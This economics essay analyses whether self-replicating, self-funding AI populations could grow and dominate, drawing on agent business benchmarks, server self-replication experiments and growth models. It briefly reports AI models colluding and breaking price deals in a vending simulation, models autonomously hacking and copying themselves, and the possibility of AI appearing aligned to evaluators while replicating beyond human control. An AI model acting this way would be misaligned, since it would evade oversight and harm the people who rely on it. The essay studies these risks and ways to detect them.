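An agent that runs a shop has to stay solvent for months, unlike a freelance agent, which sells one job at a time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the start-up Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with dishonest suppliers. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

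Fable 5 turned $500 into roughly $5,700, according to *CEO-Bench* (2026). That gain of about $430 a month would not cover a chip at $1 an hour, but it may not have to, because the final balance may already allow for some running costs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test's rules, mentions a charge of $100 for every million tokens (pieces of words) the agent produces.

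In a newer version, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished highest, with an average of $11,182. This is about $930 a month, including any starting cash, which would pay for the chip and leave $200. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors but soon undercut it, which suggests that copies of different models might struggle to keep prices high by agreement.

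*CEO-Bench* puts agents in charge of a larger simulated company, which must spend money before it can grow. In its best run, Fable 5 turned $1 million into $12.6 million, but it drew down its cash early to invest in growth and the product. A population with only a few weeks' rent in the bank could not have followed that strategy, however good its judgment.

Real shops have done worse than simulated ones. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small business that a version of Claude, called Claudius, ran in the company's offices. The business lost money in its first phase, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Newer models, better tools and a rule to check prices and delivery times before quoting largely eliminated weeks with losses. The business expanded from San Francisco to New York and London, but it still could not reliably make a profit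 on even the most popular items.

Project Vend has large gaps as a measure of v − c. People delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, a person had to approve every purchase, and staff stepped in when Claudius got into trouble. At one point it was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which US law has banned since 1958. Anthropic does not say whether it subtracted the cost of the models and all this help when it calculated the profits. Many customers were colleagues who enjoyed the experiment, so their spending is weak evidence of what strangers would pay.

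Andon Labs later opened a shop in San Francisco run by another Claude-based agent, Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The shop had lost $62,000 after four months, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent for those months came to $30,000, so the shop would have lost at least $32,000 without it. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close.

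Many new shops lose money in their first months, and the founders told Observer that they care more about finding out what an agent can't do than about making a profit. A shop that has to pay rent and wages is also a harder business than an online-only one. Still, at $15,500 a month the remaining money would last about ten weeks, with nothing left to fund a second Luna.

### Servers that buy more servers

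Making a copy is becoming less of an obstacle. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports laboratory tests in which some models set up working copies of an AI model on other computers in a fair share of attempts, though none of the copies had to earn enough to cover its running costs.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) tests self-funded copying without AI. Its rented servers share freely licensed videos, hold their own bitcoin and follow fixed rules rather than using a language model to make decisions. Every twelve hours, each server checks its money and decides whether to extend its lease or start another server. A server whose lease is about to expire sends its remaining money to the richest server it can find.

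Renting a server costs €98 for 30 days. To replicate, an AI copy pays the first 30 days' rent on a new server and gives the new copy 40 percent of its remaining bitcoin. By default, it does this only if it will still have 90 days' rent afterwards.

Both reported runs were simulations with no customers. They used the real server program, but payments went through a private test version of the Bitcoin network, orders went to an imitation server marketplace, and the "servers" were compartments on a single workstation.

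In the first run, the original server had €10,000 and no income. It and its descendants multiplied to 33 within 25 days, doubling about every five days. Then the money ran out, and by day 153 they were all gone. At €98 a month, €10,000 buys about 3,060 days of server time, or 93 days each for 33 servers. The copies earned nothing, so copying only spread the same money over more servers. Judged by its first 25 days, this population would have looked extraordinarily successful, and one funded by an investor could give the same impression.

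The second run added income from a program that paid the servers directly. Dogariu and Pouwelse set this income at ten times the rent, partly because the test network lost about half the payments. The population grew from one server to about 70 in 60 days. Because the workstation could not handle many more, the program stopped paying whenever the population reached 60 and resumed when it fell to 40. The run had 268 births and 190 deaths over 510 simulated days.

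Judging by the storage they provided, the servers ran for about 920 server-months in total, so roughly a fifth of them died each month. They died because they could not pay the rent, either during pauses in income or because the program divided the money unevenly. No host or government took any of them down. About 160 of the 270 servers lasted less than 80 days, even though average income was several times the rent whenever the program was paying. If every copy has its own wallet, d depends on how evenly the income is spread, so v and d in the formula are not separate quantities. A shared wallet would prevent many of these deaths, but a single theft or frozen account could then wipe out the whole population.

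The simulation also provides a little evidence about s. Each server inherited, with small random changes, a "caution" setting that determined how much money it kept after starting another. The researchers expected cautious servers to multiply more slowly and survive better. As expected, the less cautious half started about 50 percent more servers while income was coming in. But when income paused, the cautious half died slightly faster, at 0.0088 deaths per server per day compared with 0.0066 for the less cautious half. The researchers think the pauses were too short for savings to improve survival.

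Dogariu and Pouwelse repeat the break-even claim, concluding that the fleet can sustain and grow itself when its income covers the rent. Income equal to the rent would leave nothing for new servers, and in the run they report, income was several times the rent. In their abstract, they more carefully require income to exceed the rent, but by the formula the excess would have to be enough to replace the servers that die.

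At the simulated costs, the fleet must charge about €241 a month to store a terabyte, compared with €20 to €25 for ordinary commercial storage. It is doubtful that anyone would pay that much. The likely customers are people whose material other hosts will not keep online. Dogariu and Pouwelse leave the question of how to charge them to future work and consider it one of the main problems to solve before a live deployment.

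The fleet also depends on a shared code store. Each server checks it every minute and installs whatever the developers publish there, so whoever controls the store can change or stop every copy at once.

### Which terms has anyone measured?

Qu and colleagues complain that tests of agents rarely measure revenue and operating cost together. Here is a rough summary of the evidence on each term for an AI population that pays its own way.

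| Term | Best evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, v | 15.8% success on freelance projects; simulated and real shops | What an agent earns over months from customers it finds itself |
| Running cost, c | Caps of $50 to $150 per project; a developer's figure of $1 an hour | The full cost, including failed work and human help |
| Cost of a new copy, k | A rule in a simulation: 30 days' rent plus an inheritance | How long a new copy takes to find paying work |
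| Fraction reinvested, s | A rule in the same simulation | What developers, taxes and savings would take |
| Monthly losses, d | About a fifth in the simulation, all from unpaid rent | How often hosts and payment companies would shut copies down |

Real data exist only for v and c, and both change with every new model. The other three terms are very uncertain, and they strongly affect the growth rate. With a margin of 10 percent and the whole surplus reinvested, the population grows by 19 percent a month if a new copy costs half a month's rent and 1 percent of copies stop each month. If a new copy costs ten months' rent and 20 percent stop each month, the population shrinks by 19 percent a month.

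A company that already sells agents' work could reduce much of this uncertainty, without letting any agent replicate, by publishing what each agent earns, what it costs including human help, and how many months a new one takes to cover its own bills. Those figures would give v, c and a good estimate of k. They would be little help in estimating d for an independent population, because people at the company renew its agents' accounts and answer the host's emails.

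## Does the advantage last as the population becomes large?

A few agents can sell all their work at the going price, because they are too few to affect it. Several million agents would have to cut their prices to find enough customers, and they would bid against everyone else for chips and electricity. So as the population grows, v falls and c rises in the growth formula g = s(v − c)/k − d.

An invented example shows where growth could stop. While the population is tiny, each copy earns $1.15 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Starting another copy costs as much as running one for a month. The copies spend their whole surplus on new copies, and 5 percent of copies stop running each month. For every percentage point of the economy's computing power that the copies use, each copy's hourly earnings fall by half a cent and its hourly costs rise by a quarter of a cent. Everyone else's computing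 power grows by 3 percent a year, or about a quarter of a percent a month.

| Share of computing power | Earnings per hour | Cost per hour | Population's monthly growth | Monthly advantage over the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | $1.150 | $1.000 | 10.0% | 9.8 points |
| 5% | $1.125 | $1.013 | 6.1% | 5.9 points |
| 10% | $1.100 | $1.025 | 2.3% | 2.1 points |
| 12.8% | $1.086 | $1.032 | 0.2% | 0 |
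| 20% | $1.050 | $1.050 | −5.0% | −5.3 points |

The population's growth rate falls as its share rises, and matches everyone else's at a share of about 13 percent. The share rises below that level and falls above it, so a tiny population grows until it reaches about 13 percent and then stays there. Each copy still earns about 5 percent more than it costs, but nearly all of that surplus is spent on replacing copies that stop.

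A better model would settle at a higher share, though not necessarily above half. If each copy earned $1.30 at the start, the population would grow by 25 percent a month while it was rare and settle at about 32 percent. With the original earnings, the population could pass half only if prices and costs responded to its size about a quarter as strongly.

Rising costs slow the population's growth less if its main competitors are AIs run by companies. If its demand raises the rent on chips, companies that rent chips pay more too, so they gain no advantage over it, though people and firms that use few chips do.

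### A market worth a few billion dollars

How quickly earnings fall as the population grows depends on how much of the work customers want. Fraud is a useful example because an independent AI population could attempt it without a legal identity. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or manager and persuades a firm to send money to the wrong account. Reported losses from this scam were almost $3.05 billion in 2025, according to CyberScoop's coverage of the FBI's annual report.

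Five percent of that is about $150 million a year. At $15,000 a chip, this would be enough to rent 10,000 chips, far more than the sixteen the population began with.

But world output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year, so $150 million is about one and a half millionths of it. The entire scam market comes to 0.003 percent. (Stolen money is a transfer, not output, but the comparison gives the scale.) The FBI counts only what victims report to it, so the true figure is surely higher. Even if it were ten times higher, an AI population that replaced every human scammer would take in the equivalent of 0.03 percent of world output. The ten costliest types of crime on the FBI's list, which include investment fraud and fake technical support, add up to about $18 billion, or less than 0.02 percent.

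This market isn't growing very fast either. Nacha, which governs the US network for direct bank transfers, reports in *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025) that losses were close to $2.8 billion in 2024 and have been fairly consistent in recent years. A population that started with 5 percent of the market and doubled every four months would fill it in less than eighteen months. It would probably slow down well before then, since firms that kept losing money would start confirming payments by phone.

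The population could still use the income to enter other lines of work, where the limit might be higher. But to dominate an economy, it has to sell the kinds of work that most of the economy's income is spent on.

### From more work to more income

Suppose that AI can do some work of nearly every kind. Its share of income then depends on how easily its work can replace everything else that goes into production, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let A be the quantity of AI work and B the quantity of all other inputs, mainly human work. A standard formula for total output, Y, assumes that σ is constant:

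Y = [aA^ρ + (1 − a)B^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The constant a sets how much weight AI work has in production. In a competitive market, the price of an input equals the extra output from one more unit of it. Differentiating Y with respect to A and B, and dividing one result by the other, gives the price of AI work relative to the price of other inputs:

price ratio = a/(1 − a) × (A/B)^(−1/σ)

AI work gets cheaper as it becomes more plentiful, and the fall is steeper when σ is small. Income is price times quantity, so multiplying by A/B gives the ratio of AI income to other income:

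income ratio = a/(1 − a) × (A/B)^(1 − 1/σ)

If σ is above 1, AI's share of income rises as the quantity of AI work increases. If σ is exactly 1, the fall in price cancels the rise in quantity, so the share stays the same. If σ is below 1, the price falls so far that the share shrinks. In the table, AI starts with 0.1 percent of all income, and the quantity of AI work then grows a millionfold relative to everything else.

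| σ | Relative price of AI work falls by a factor of | AI's final share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 trillion | 0.0000001% |
| 0.8 | 32 million | 0.003% |
| 1 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1.6 | 5,600 | 15% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 100 | 91% |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 (no fall) | 99.9% |

A millionfold increase is large but not absurd. If the world's AI computing power kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would grow a millionfold in between twelve and thirteen years. A population that started with a millionth of all income, instead of a thousandth, would need a trillionfold increase to reach half of all income at σ = 2.

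Ordinary computers have already gone through a similar expansion. Conversable Economist (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, while the person at the desk is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. If computing had started with 0.1 percent of income and σ had been 1.6, an increase of that size would have raised its share to one half, but the actual share came nowhere near that. This is decent evidence against a high elasticity for computers as people have used them so far, but weaker evidence about AI agents, because a computer from 1990 could not do a whole job by itself.

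The shares in the table also cover all AI work. An independent population's copies and a company's agents would be close substitutes, so the population's share of AI income would roughly match its share of AI work. If AI earned half of all income and the population did a fifth of the AI work, it would earn about 10 percent of all income. For the population to dominate, AI would have to earn more than half of all income, and the population would have to earn most of that.

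### Workers who can be copied

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson makes the best-known case that copyable workers would take over. He considers uploads, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains, and imagines one who is a contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied whenever the copy could repay a loan for its computer and still earn enough to find its life worth living. Each new copy competes with the existing lawyers and lowers their wages, and copying continues until wages reach the lowest level she would accept.

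Even if most uploads refused to be copied on these terms, a few willing ones would bring wages down to near the lowest wage any of them would accept. Copies of a single lawyer could make up a large fraction of the legal profession, and many other lawyers would lose their work. This closely resembles the biological result that mutants able to live on less food can invade a population.

Hanson later told Gizmodo that wages would end up at the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. With a million copies, the training cost per copy is negligible, and v in the growth formula falls almost to c. The competition that lets the copies take over a profession also removes most of the surplus that paid for copying. After that, their number in the profession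 can grow only about as fast as demand for its work.

He also lists things that would slow the takeover. Factories have to build the hardware, someone has to fund it, and governments may forbid copying. A large group of copies might also do badly at work that needs diverse ideas.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds machine workers to a standard growth model. Output depends on labor, ordinary computers and all other capital, and labor is the sum of human work and work by machines intelligent enough to replace it. As long as such machines are too expensive to build, wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until an extra one is worth no more than an extra ordinary computer. From then on, wages fall along with the price of computers.

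Economic growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent if computer prices halve every two years and Hanson's other assumptions, which he calls conservative, hold. Keeping some jobs exclusively human has a surprisingly small effect. If labor in those jobs still earns 5 percent of output, compared with the 25 percent that all labor used to earn, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

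Yet the machines in this model could greatly outnumber people and do nearly all the work without earning most of the income, so they don't dominate income by the definition used here. They take over the 25 percent that labor used to earn. (Labor's share is this low because Hanson counts education and training as capital.) Ordinary computers earn another 2 percent, which brings the total for both kinds of computers to 27 percent, while other capital earns 50 percent. The model leaves the remaining 23 percent unassigned, but even if computers received all of it, they would earn only half of the income.

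*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) also treats machine labor as a perfect substitute for human labor. Korinek and Stiglitz show that, in the short run, each added unit of machine labor earns a wage but lowers the wages of existing workers, and owners of capital gain exactly what those workers lose. In the long run, investors respond by building more capital. If they can do so without friction, human wages may end up no lower than before, but the human share of income falls toward zero.

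### Jobs that still need people

Replacing people in some jobs is different from replacing them in all jobs. Aghion, Jones and Jones divide production into many tasks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Machines can fully replace people in any automated task, but different tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so more machine-made bread does not make up for a shortage of nurses.

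If machines do a fraction β of the tasks, with a quantity K of capital, and people do the rest with a quantity L of labor, the ratio of machine income to human income is:

[β/(1 − β)]^(1/σ) × (K/L)^(1 − 1/σ)

The first factor is new and grows as machines take over more tasks, so automation raises the machines' share. The second factor is the one from the previous formula, except that σ now measures how well one task can replace another. If σ is below 1, adding more machines lowers their share.

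Hanson's more detailed model also has many types of job, with machines replacing people in one after another. The important difference is that σ between jobs is 1 in his model but less than 1 in Aghion and colleagues' model. The table shows how much this difference affects income shares when there are 10,000 units of capital per unit of labor. Each share is of the combined income of machines and workers.

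| Tasks that machines do | Machine share if σ = 1 | Machine share if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 99% | 49.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

At σ = 0.5, machines that do nine tenths of all tasks earn less than 1 percent of income, because what they make is so cheap. Their share of income then jumps as they take over the last few tasks. If they keep doing 99 percent of tasks while their number rises another hundredfold, their share of income drops from about half to 1 percent.

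In one scenario from Aghion and colleagues, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at about one third, so people keep around two thirds of income while doing an ever smaller fraction of the tasks. That result depends on the pace of automation, which the economists admit nobody knows enough to model properly.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, illustrates such a weak link with a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly but still needs a person to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that within tasks in key sectors of the US economy, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than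 the productivity of labor. They conclude that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve rapidly. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their paper projects output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100.

These projections depend on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that σ is below 1, which may well describe the past. But the weak-link argument also depends on there being some tasks that machines can't do, or at least take over only slowly. If AI and robots could do everything, β would be 1, and the human term would disappear from the formula whatever the value of σ. People would then do only the work that customers want a person to do, for example because, as Hanson mentions, having a human servant confers status.

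### How substitutable is AI, so far?

A 2021 study by Oberfield and Raval estimates an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 between ordinary capital and labor in the United States. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) cites that range but notes that it isn't specific to AI. Even at 0.7, AI's share of income in the millionfold calculation would fall from 0.1 percent to 0.0003 percent. In the 2026 paper's own model of a developing economy, cheaper AI reduces the demand for formal workers if the elasticity between AI and formal labor is above 1, and increases it if the elasticity is below 1.

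*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an elasticity between tasks of 1.17, with a standard error of 1.64, and calls the estimate poorly identified. AI's share in the millionfold calculation ends at 0.7 percent if the elasticity is 1.17, but at 88 percent if it is one standard error higher. Subtracting one standard error gives a negative elasticity, which is impossible.

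In AI research, whether the advantage lasts depends on what counts as an input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses yearly data on individual firms to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers' labor. When the input is total research computing, the estimate is 2.58, which means each easily replaces the other. When the input is instead the number of experiments at close to the scale of the best models, the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers, human or artificial, would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

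None of these studies measures how well AI could replace everything else in an economy. They also estimate σ from modest changes, so applying their estimates to a millionfold change means extrapolating far beyond the data. An elasticity of 2 or more for the whole economy is possible, but there is little evidence for it. The elasticity may also rise over time, because each task that AI learns to do makes it a better substitute for people.

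### If AI produces its own chips and power

So far, the population has had to buy its inputs from an economy that might not expand to meet its needs. AI that designed chips, ran the factories and directed robots to build power plants could increase the supply as it grew. If this kept the cost of a copy at $1 an hour however many there were, the population in the opening example of the 13 percent ceiling would settle at 19.5 percent instead of 12.8. It would still stop growing, because the price of its work would keep falling as it grew.

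The price of the agents' work might fall less if AI-run industries were also the customers. Agents could sell chip designs to a factory, which would sell chips to a data center, which would rent them to more agents. Demand for the agents' work would then grow with their population and depend less on human customers. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if machines can reproduce both labor and capital cheaply enough, the economy can grow exponentially by accumulating more of each, without further technical progress. An AI population could then keep growing faster than the economy even after its share passed one half.

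A loop like this can't grow much faster than its slowest part. If the number of chips could double every year but power plants took three years to double, growth would eventually slow to about 26 percent a year, unless each chip came to need less electricity. The supply of skilled people may also limit growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that if AI can do only some parts of the research that improves AI, a shortage of human researchers reduces the value of adding more computing power.

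The world's AI chips already need over 10 gigawatts of electricity. At today's efficiency, the millionfold increase would require nearly 3,000 times the world's average electricity output of roughly 3,500 gigawatts. Even if each watt did a thousand times as much work, AI would need about three times as much electricity as the world now produces. Most of the increase would therefore have to come from efficiency, as it did with desktop computers.

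Chips may also become cheaper as factories gain experience making them. In a variant of Hanson's model where computer prices fall this way, growth is extremely sensitive to how much work machines can do. When the share of output that goes to exclusively human labor falls from 25 percent to 24.1 percent, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 24 percent, growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. This sensitivity is more a reason to doubt the model than to rely on its forecast. Cheaper chips would also help every other user of AI, so an independent population would gain no advantage over company-run AI unless it kept the savings to itself.

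Factories cannot produce every input. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek suggest that rapid AI-driven growth could continue for some time before land or energy limited it. In Korinek and Stiglitz's account, the pressure on people is mild at first, because AI mostly needs things like silicon that humans have little use for, and people also benefit from cheap AI work. Later, AI and people compete for land and energy, whose prices may rise beyond what most people can afford.

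Much of the income could then go to landowners. Korinek and Stiglitz show that if land is hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, its share of income keeps rising as labor and capital become more plentiful. An AI population might do almost all the work and still receive less than half of the income, unless it had also bought the land.

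## Can market prices hold back machines that favour making more machines?

Suppose firms buy machines that make both goods for sale and the next generation of machines, and the machines' software sets how much of each they make. Software that favours making machines over goods might then become more common, even if no buyer wants it to.

In April 2023, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* called for a formal model of the evolutionary argument about AI. Ely and Szentes provided one that covers only company-run AI. A software version's share is the fraction of all machines that run it.

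### An economy of machines that make machines

Production requires hardware and electricity. Natural resources limit the supply of electricity, which Ely and Szentes fix at 1. With this supply, H units of hardware produce F(H, 1) units of output, which can become either consumption goods or new hardware. Hardware lasts one generation, so replacing it takes H units of output, and people consume the remaining F(H, 1) − H. Consumption is highest when one more unit of hardware would add exactly one unit of output, just enough to replace itself.

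Suppose, for illustration, that F(H, 1) is 4H/(1 + H), with quantities in millions. One million machines then make two million units of output. Half of that replaces the machines, and the other half is left for people to consume. No other number of machines would leave more. Three million machines make three million units, which is only enough to replace the machines, leaving nothing to consume.

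A machine is one unit of hardware and its software. The software has a single parameter, h, the number of copies of itself the machine makes before making any consumption goods. Each copy runs the same software. A normal machine has h = 1, so it replaces itself and uses the rest of its output to make consumption goods for people. In the example, a variant with h = 1.5 and a normal supply of electricity makes one and a half copies on average, which leaves only half a unit of consumption goods.

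The firm that owns a machine cannot change h, but it decides how much electricity the machine gets and can unplug it. Ely and Szentes call this "a best case scenario for humans".

Suppose a copying error creates a few variants. Normal machines replace themselves one for one, so a variant spreads if its growth factor, the number of descendants it leaves per generation, stays above 1. Prices can prevent this only by giving firms a reason to supply the variants with less electricity.

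### What buyers know about the software

If buyers understand the software perfectly, each version can have its own price. Suppose consumption goods and normal machines both cost 1, and any machine with h above 1 costs nothing. At full power, the variant with h = 1.5 uses electricity that costs 1 to make half a unit of consumption goods and copies that nobody will pay for. Running it loses money, so its owner leaves it off and the variant dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these always eliminate variants with h above 1.

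But perfect knowledge holds the variant back only if prices are also right. If every version sells for 1, the variant's owner earns 2 from its output, the same as the owner of a normal machine, and has no reason to cut its power. These prices also form a competitive equilibrium, but any variant with h above 1 would invade it. A modest discount might not be enough either. In the example, the owner of a variant with h = 1.5 keeps running it at full power unless its copies sell for less than 36 percent of the normal price.

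The price of a variant depends largely on what buyers expect its copies to sell for, so either a low or a high price can sustain itself. The theorem shows that stable, efficient equilibria exist when buyers have perfect knowledge, but it doesn't show that a market would reach one.

At the other extreme, buyers know nothing about the software. All machines then sell at one price and get the same amount of electricity, so any variant with h above 1 invades.

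In another equilibrium, machines make only machines. In the example, three million of them each get a third of the normal amount of electricity and make exactly one copy, and people consume nothing. Ely and Szentes show that this equilibrium is stable. A variant with a lower h would fail to replace itself, and one with a higher h would gain nothing, because it would get only enough electricity for one copy.

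The most realistic case lies in between. Buyers see a noisy reading of how many copies a machine's parent made, and the machine's price can depend on that reading. Ely and Szentes find that, under their assumptions about the errors, the only stable equilibrium has zero human consumption, however small the errors are. *An Economy of AI Agents* calls this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the result that competitive markets are efficient.

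### Why a small excess goes unnoticed

Suppose each reading equals the true number of copies plus a random error between −a and a. Normal machines make one copy each, so their readings fall between 1 − a and 1 + a. In equilibrium, buyers are sure that any machine with a reading in this range is normal, and they pay the same price for all of them.

A variant that makes h copies, with h slightly above 1, gets a reading in the normal range if its error is no more than 1 + a − h. Let G(x) be the probability that the error is at most x. The worst that can happen after an abnormal reading is that all the copies die out, while copies with a normal reading get the usual amount of electricity. The variant's growth factor is therefore at least:

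h × G(1 + a − h)

At h = 1 this bound equals 1. Its slope there is G(a) − g(a), where g is the probability density of the error. G(a) is 1, because no error exceeds a. Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous, so it must fall to zero at the edge of the range, which makes g(a) 0. The slope is therefore 1, so the growth factor must exceed 1 for some h slightly above 1.

A variant that makes 1 percent too many copies gains the full 1 percent. It can be detected only when the error is within 0.01 of its maximum, which is very rare. Halving the excess halves the gain but reduces the risk of detection by more than half, so there is always an excess small enough for the gain to outweigh the risk.

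For example, suppose a is 0.1 and the error has a triangular distribution from −0.1 to 0.1 with its peak at zero. A machine with h = 1.01 then has a 0.5 percent chance of an abnormal reading, so its growth factor is at least 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.00495.

### How long an invasion would take

At that rate, the variant grows about half a percent faster per generation than normal machines. If its growth stayed constant, it would go from one in a million to parity in about 2,800 generations. This is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that all copies with abnormal readings die out. If they all survived, the growth factor would be 1.01 and parity would take about 1,400 generations.

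The model doesn't specify how long a generation is. If it is the working life of a chip, say five years, the variant takes 2,800 generations, or 14,000 years, to reach parity. If it is a day, the variant takes less than eight years. A one-day generation suits software that copies itself onto existing computers, but in the model, software spreads only onto newly made hardware.

More accurate readings slow the invasion but don't restore stability. With triangular errors and a small a, the bound is highest for a variant whose excess is about a², which has an advantage of about a²/2 per generation. Errors one tenth as large therefore make the guaranteed growth about a hundred times slower.

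| Largest error, a | Excess copies that maximize the bound | Guaranteed growth per generation | Generations from one in a million to parity, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19% | 10.4% | 140 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 276,000 |

A variant that grows slowly can still have a fair chance of lasting. Suppose h = 1.01 means that a machine always makes one copy and has a 1 percent chance of making a second. With a 0.5 percent chance of losing everything to an abnormal reading, a single variant would have about an even chance of founding a lasting line despite its tiny advantage, because the risk of dying out in any one generation is also tiny.

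Growth is also unlikely to stay constant for thousands of generations. By the time variants made up a tenth of all machines, buyers could hardly still be certain that every machine was normal. The proof covers a small number of variants in an otherwise normal population, and Ely and Szentes don't show what happens between that point and zero consumption.

Suppose firms in the example can scrap surplus machines for free. If the variant with h = 1.01 replaced every normal machine, firms would scrap about 1 percent of each new generation, and human consumption would fall by only 1 percent. With h = 2, consumption would fall by about two thirds, and only at h = 4 would it reach zero. Ely and Szentes say that free disposal does not qualitatively change their results, presumably because variants with higher h could keep invading. Still, the collapse would take a long series of invasions, and people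 would get poorer along the way.

People would have plenty of time to respond, but in the model they can only adjust the electricity. By the end, adjusting it no longer helps, because the machines would turn any extra output into copies of themselves. Real firms could also reinstall an old version of the software if someone had kept it.

### When the errors have a sharp edge

The proof depends on the density of the errors falling smoothly to zero at the edge of the range. If errors are uniform instead, meaning that every value between −a and a is equally likely, the density at the edge is 1/(2a). The slope of the bound at h = 1 is then:

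1 − 1/(2a)

This is negative whenever a is below one half. The table compares the two distributions at a = 0.1.

| Copies made, h | Abnormal readings, triangular | Growth factor at least | Abnormal readings, uniform | Growth factor at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.00095 | 0.5% | 0.996 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.00495 | 5% | 0.960 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 | 10% | 0.918 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 | 25% | 0.788 |

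With uniform errors, a machine that makes 1 percent too many copies has a 5 percent chance of exposing itself, so its guaranteed growth factor is below 1. This proof therefore no longer shows that variants invade.

It also doesn't show that normal machines are safe, because the true growth factor could be above 1 even if its lower bound is below 1. If buyers discarded every machine with an abnormal reading, the bound would be exact and every variant with h above 1 would shrink, but showing that prices lead buyers to do this would require a further argument.

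In Ely and Szentes's model, errors in a reading can be any size, as in a bell curve. A normal machine could therefore produce any reading, so buyers assume that every reading comes from a normal machine. Even if the typical error is 0.01, a machine with a reading of 1.5 sells at full price, and a variant that makes 1.5 copies grows by 50 percent per generation.

The buyers in the model ignore strong evidence of variants because they are completely certain that variants don't exist. A sensible buyer wouldn't ignore it. If even one machine in a million made 1.5 copies, a reading of 1.5 would almost certainly come from one of them, because a normal machine would give that reading only if the error were fifty times the typical size. A buyer who allowed for variants would detect the large ones, but not one whose excess is a tenth of the typical error. The result is therefore much more convincing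 for small, slow variants than for large, fast ones.

Ordinary suspicion would not stop the small variants, but a strict rule might. Suppose that, with the triangular errors, firms had to scrap every machine with a reading above 1.08, even though normal machines can have readings up to 1.1. They would scrap 2 percent of the copies of normal machines and 4.5 percent of the copies of the variant with h = 1.01. Relative to normal machines, that variant would shrink by about 1.6 percent per generation, and variants with any other h above 1 would shrink too. The drawback is that normal machines would have to make about 2 percent more copies to replace the ones scrapped.

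Firms in the model would not adopt this rule on their own. A machine with a reading of 1.09 is almost certainly normal and works as well as any other, so a firm that scraps it bears the whole cost and gets almost none of the benefit. A regulator or an industry standard would have to require it. The rule would also fail if variants could fake lower readings. Lo and Zhao, who consider direct human limits on replication, note that an AI might appear aligned to evaluators or replicate through channels beyond human control.

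### Records, recalls and liability

In the model, the reading attached to a machine describes only its parent's output. A record going back many generations would be far more informative, because the random errors would average out while the variant's excess would not. With the triangular errors, after about 420 generations the average reading of a lineage with h = 1.01 would be five standard deviations above normal, a level that fewer than one normal lineage in a million would reach by chance. By then, a variant that started at one machine in a million would make up at most about 60 in a million.

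Exact copying makes an audit even easier. Buyers may be unable to predict what a piece of software will do, but they can easily check whether two files are identical. Firms could pool readings from thousands of machines running the same file and detect an excess of 1 percent within a generation. They could also reject any file that differs from an approved one. This would screen out copying errors, but it would be less useful against a new model that developers had trained on purpose, since its file would be different anyway.

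Without exact copying, the variant might not spread. If one copy in a hundred reverted to normal, a growth factor of 1.01 would fall slightly below 1. Inexact copying isn't a reliable safeguard, though, because errors could equally produce variants with a higher h. A developer who trains each generation of AI anew may change how much it favors making more AI by far more than 1 percent, in either direction.

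The model has no recalls. If a variant were discovered after a thousand generations, a manufacturer could trace and replace all its descendants, provided somebody had kept sales records. The model also has no liability. A firm knows how many machines it has sold, even if the public reading is noisy, but it has no reason to report an excess. A penalty for hiding the excess, or a charge on every machine sold beyond one replacement, would give it a reason.

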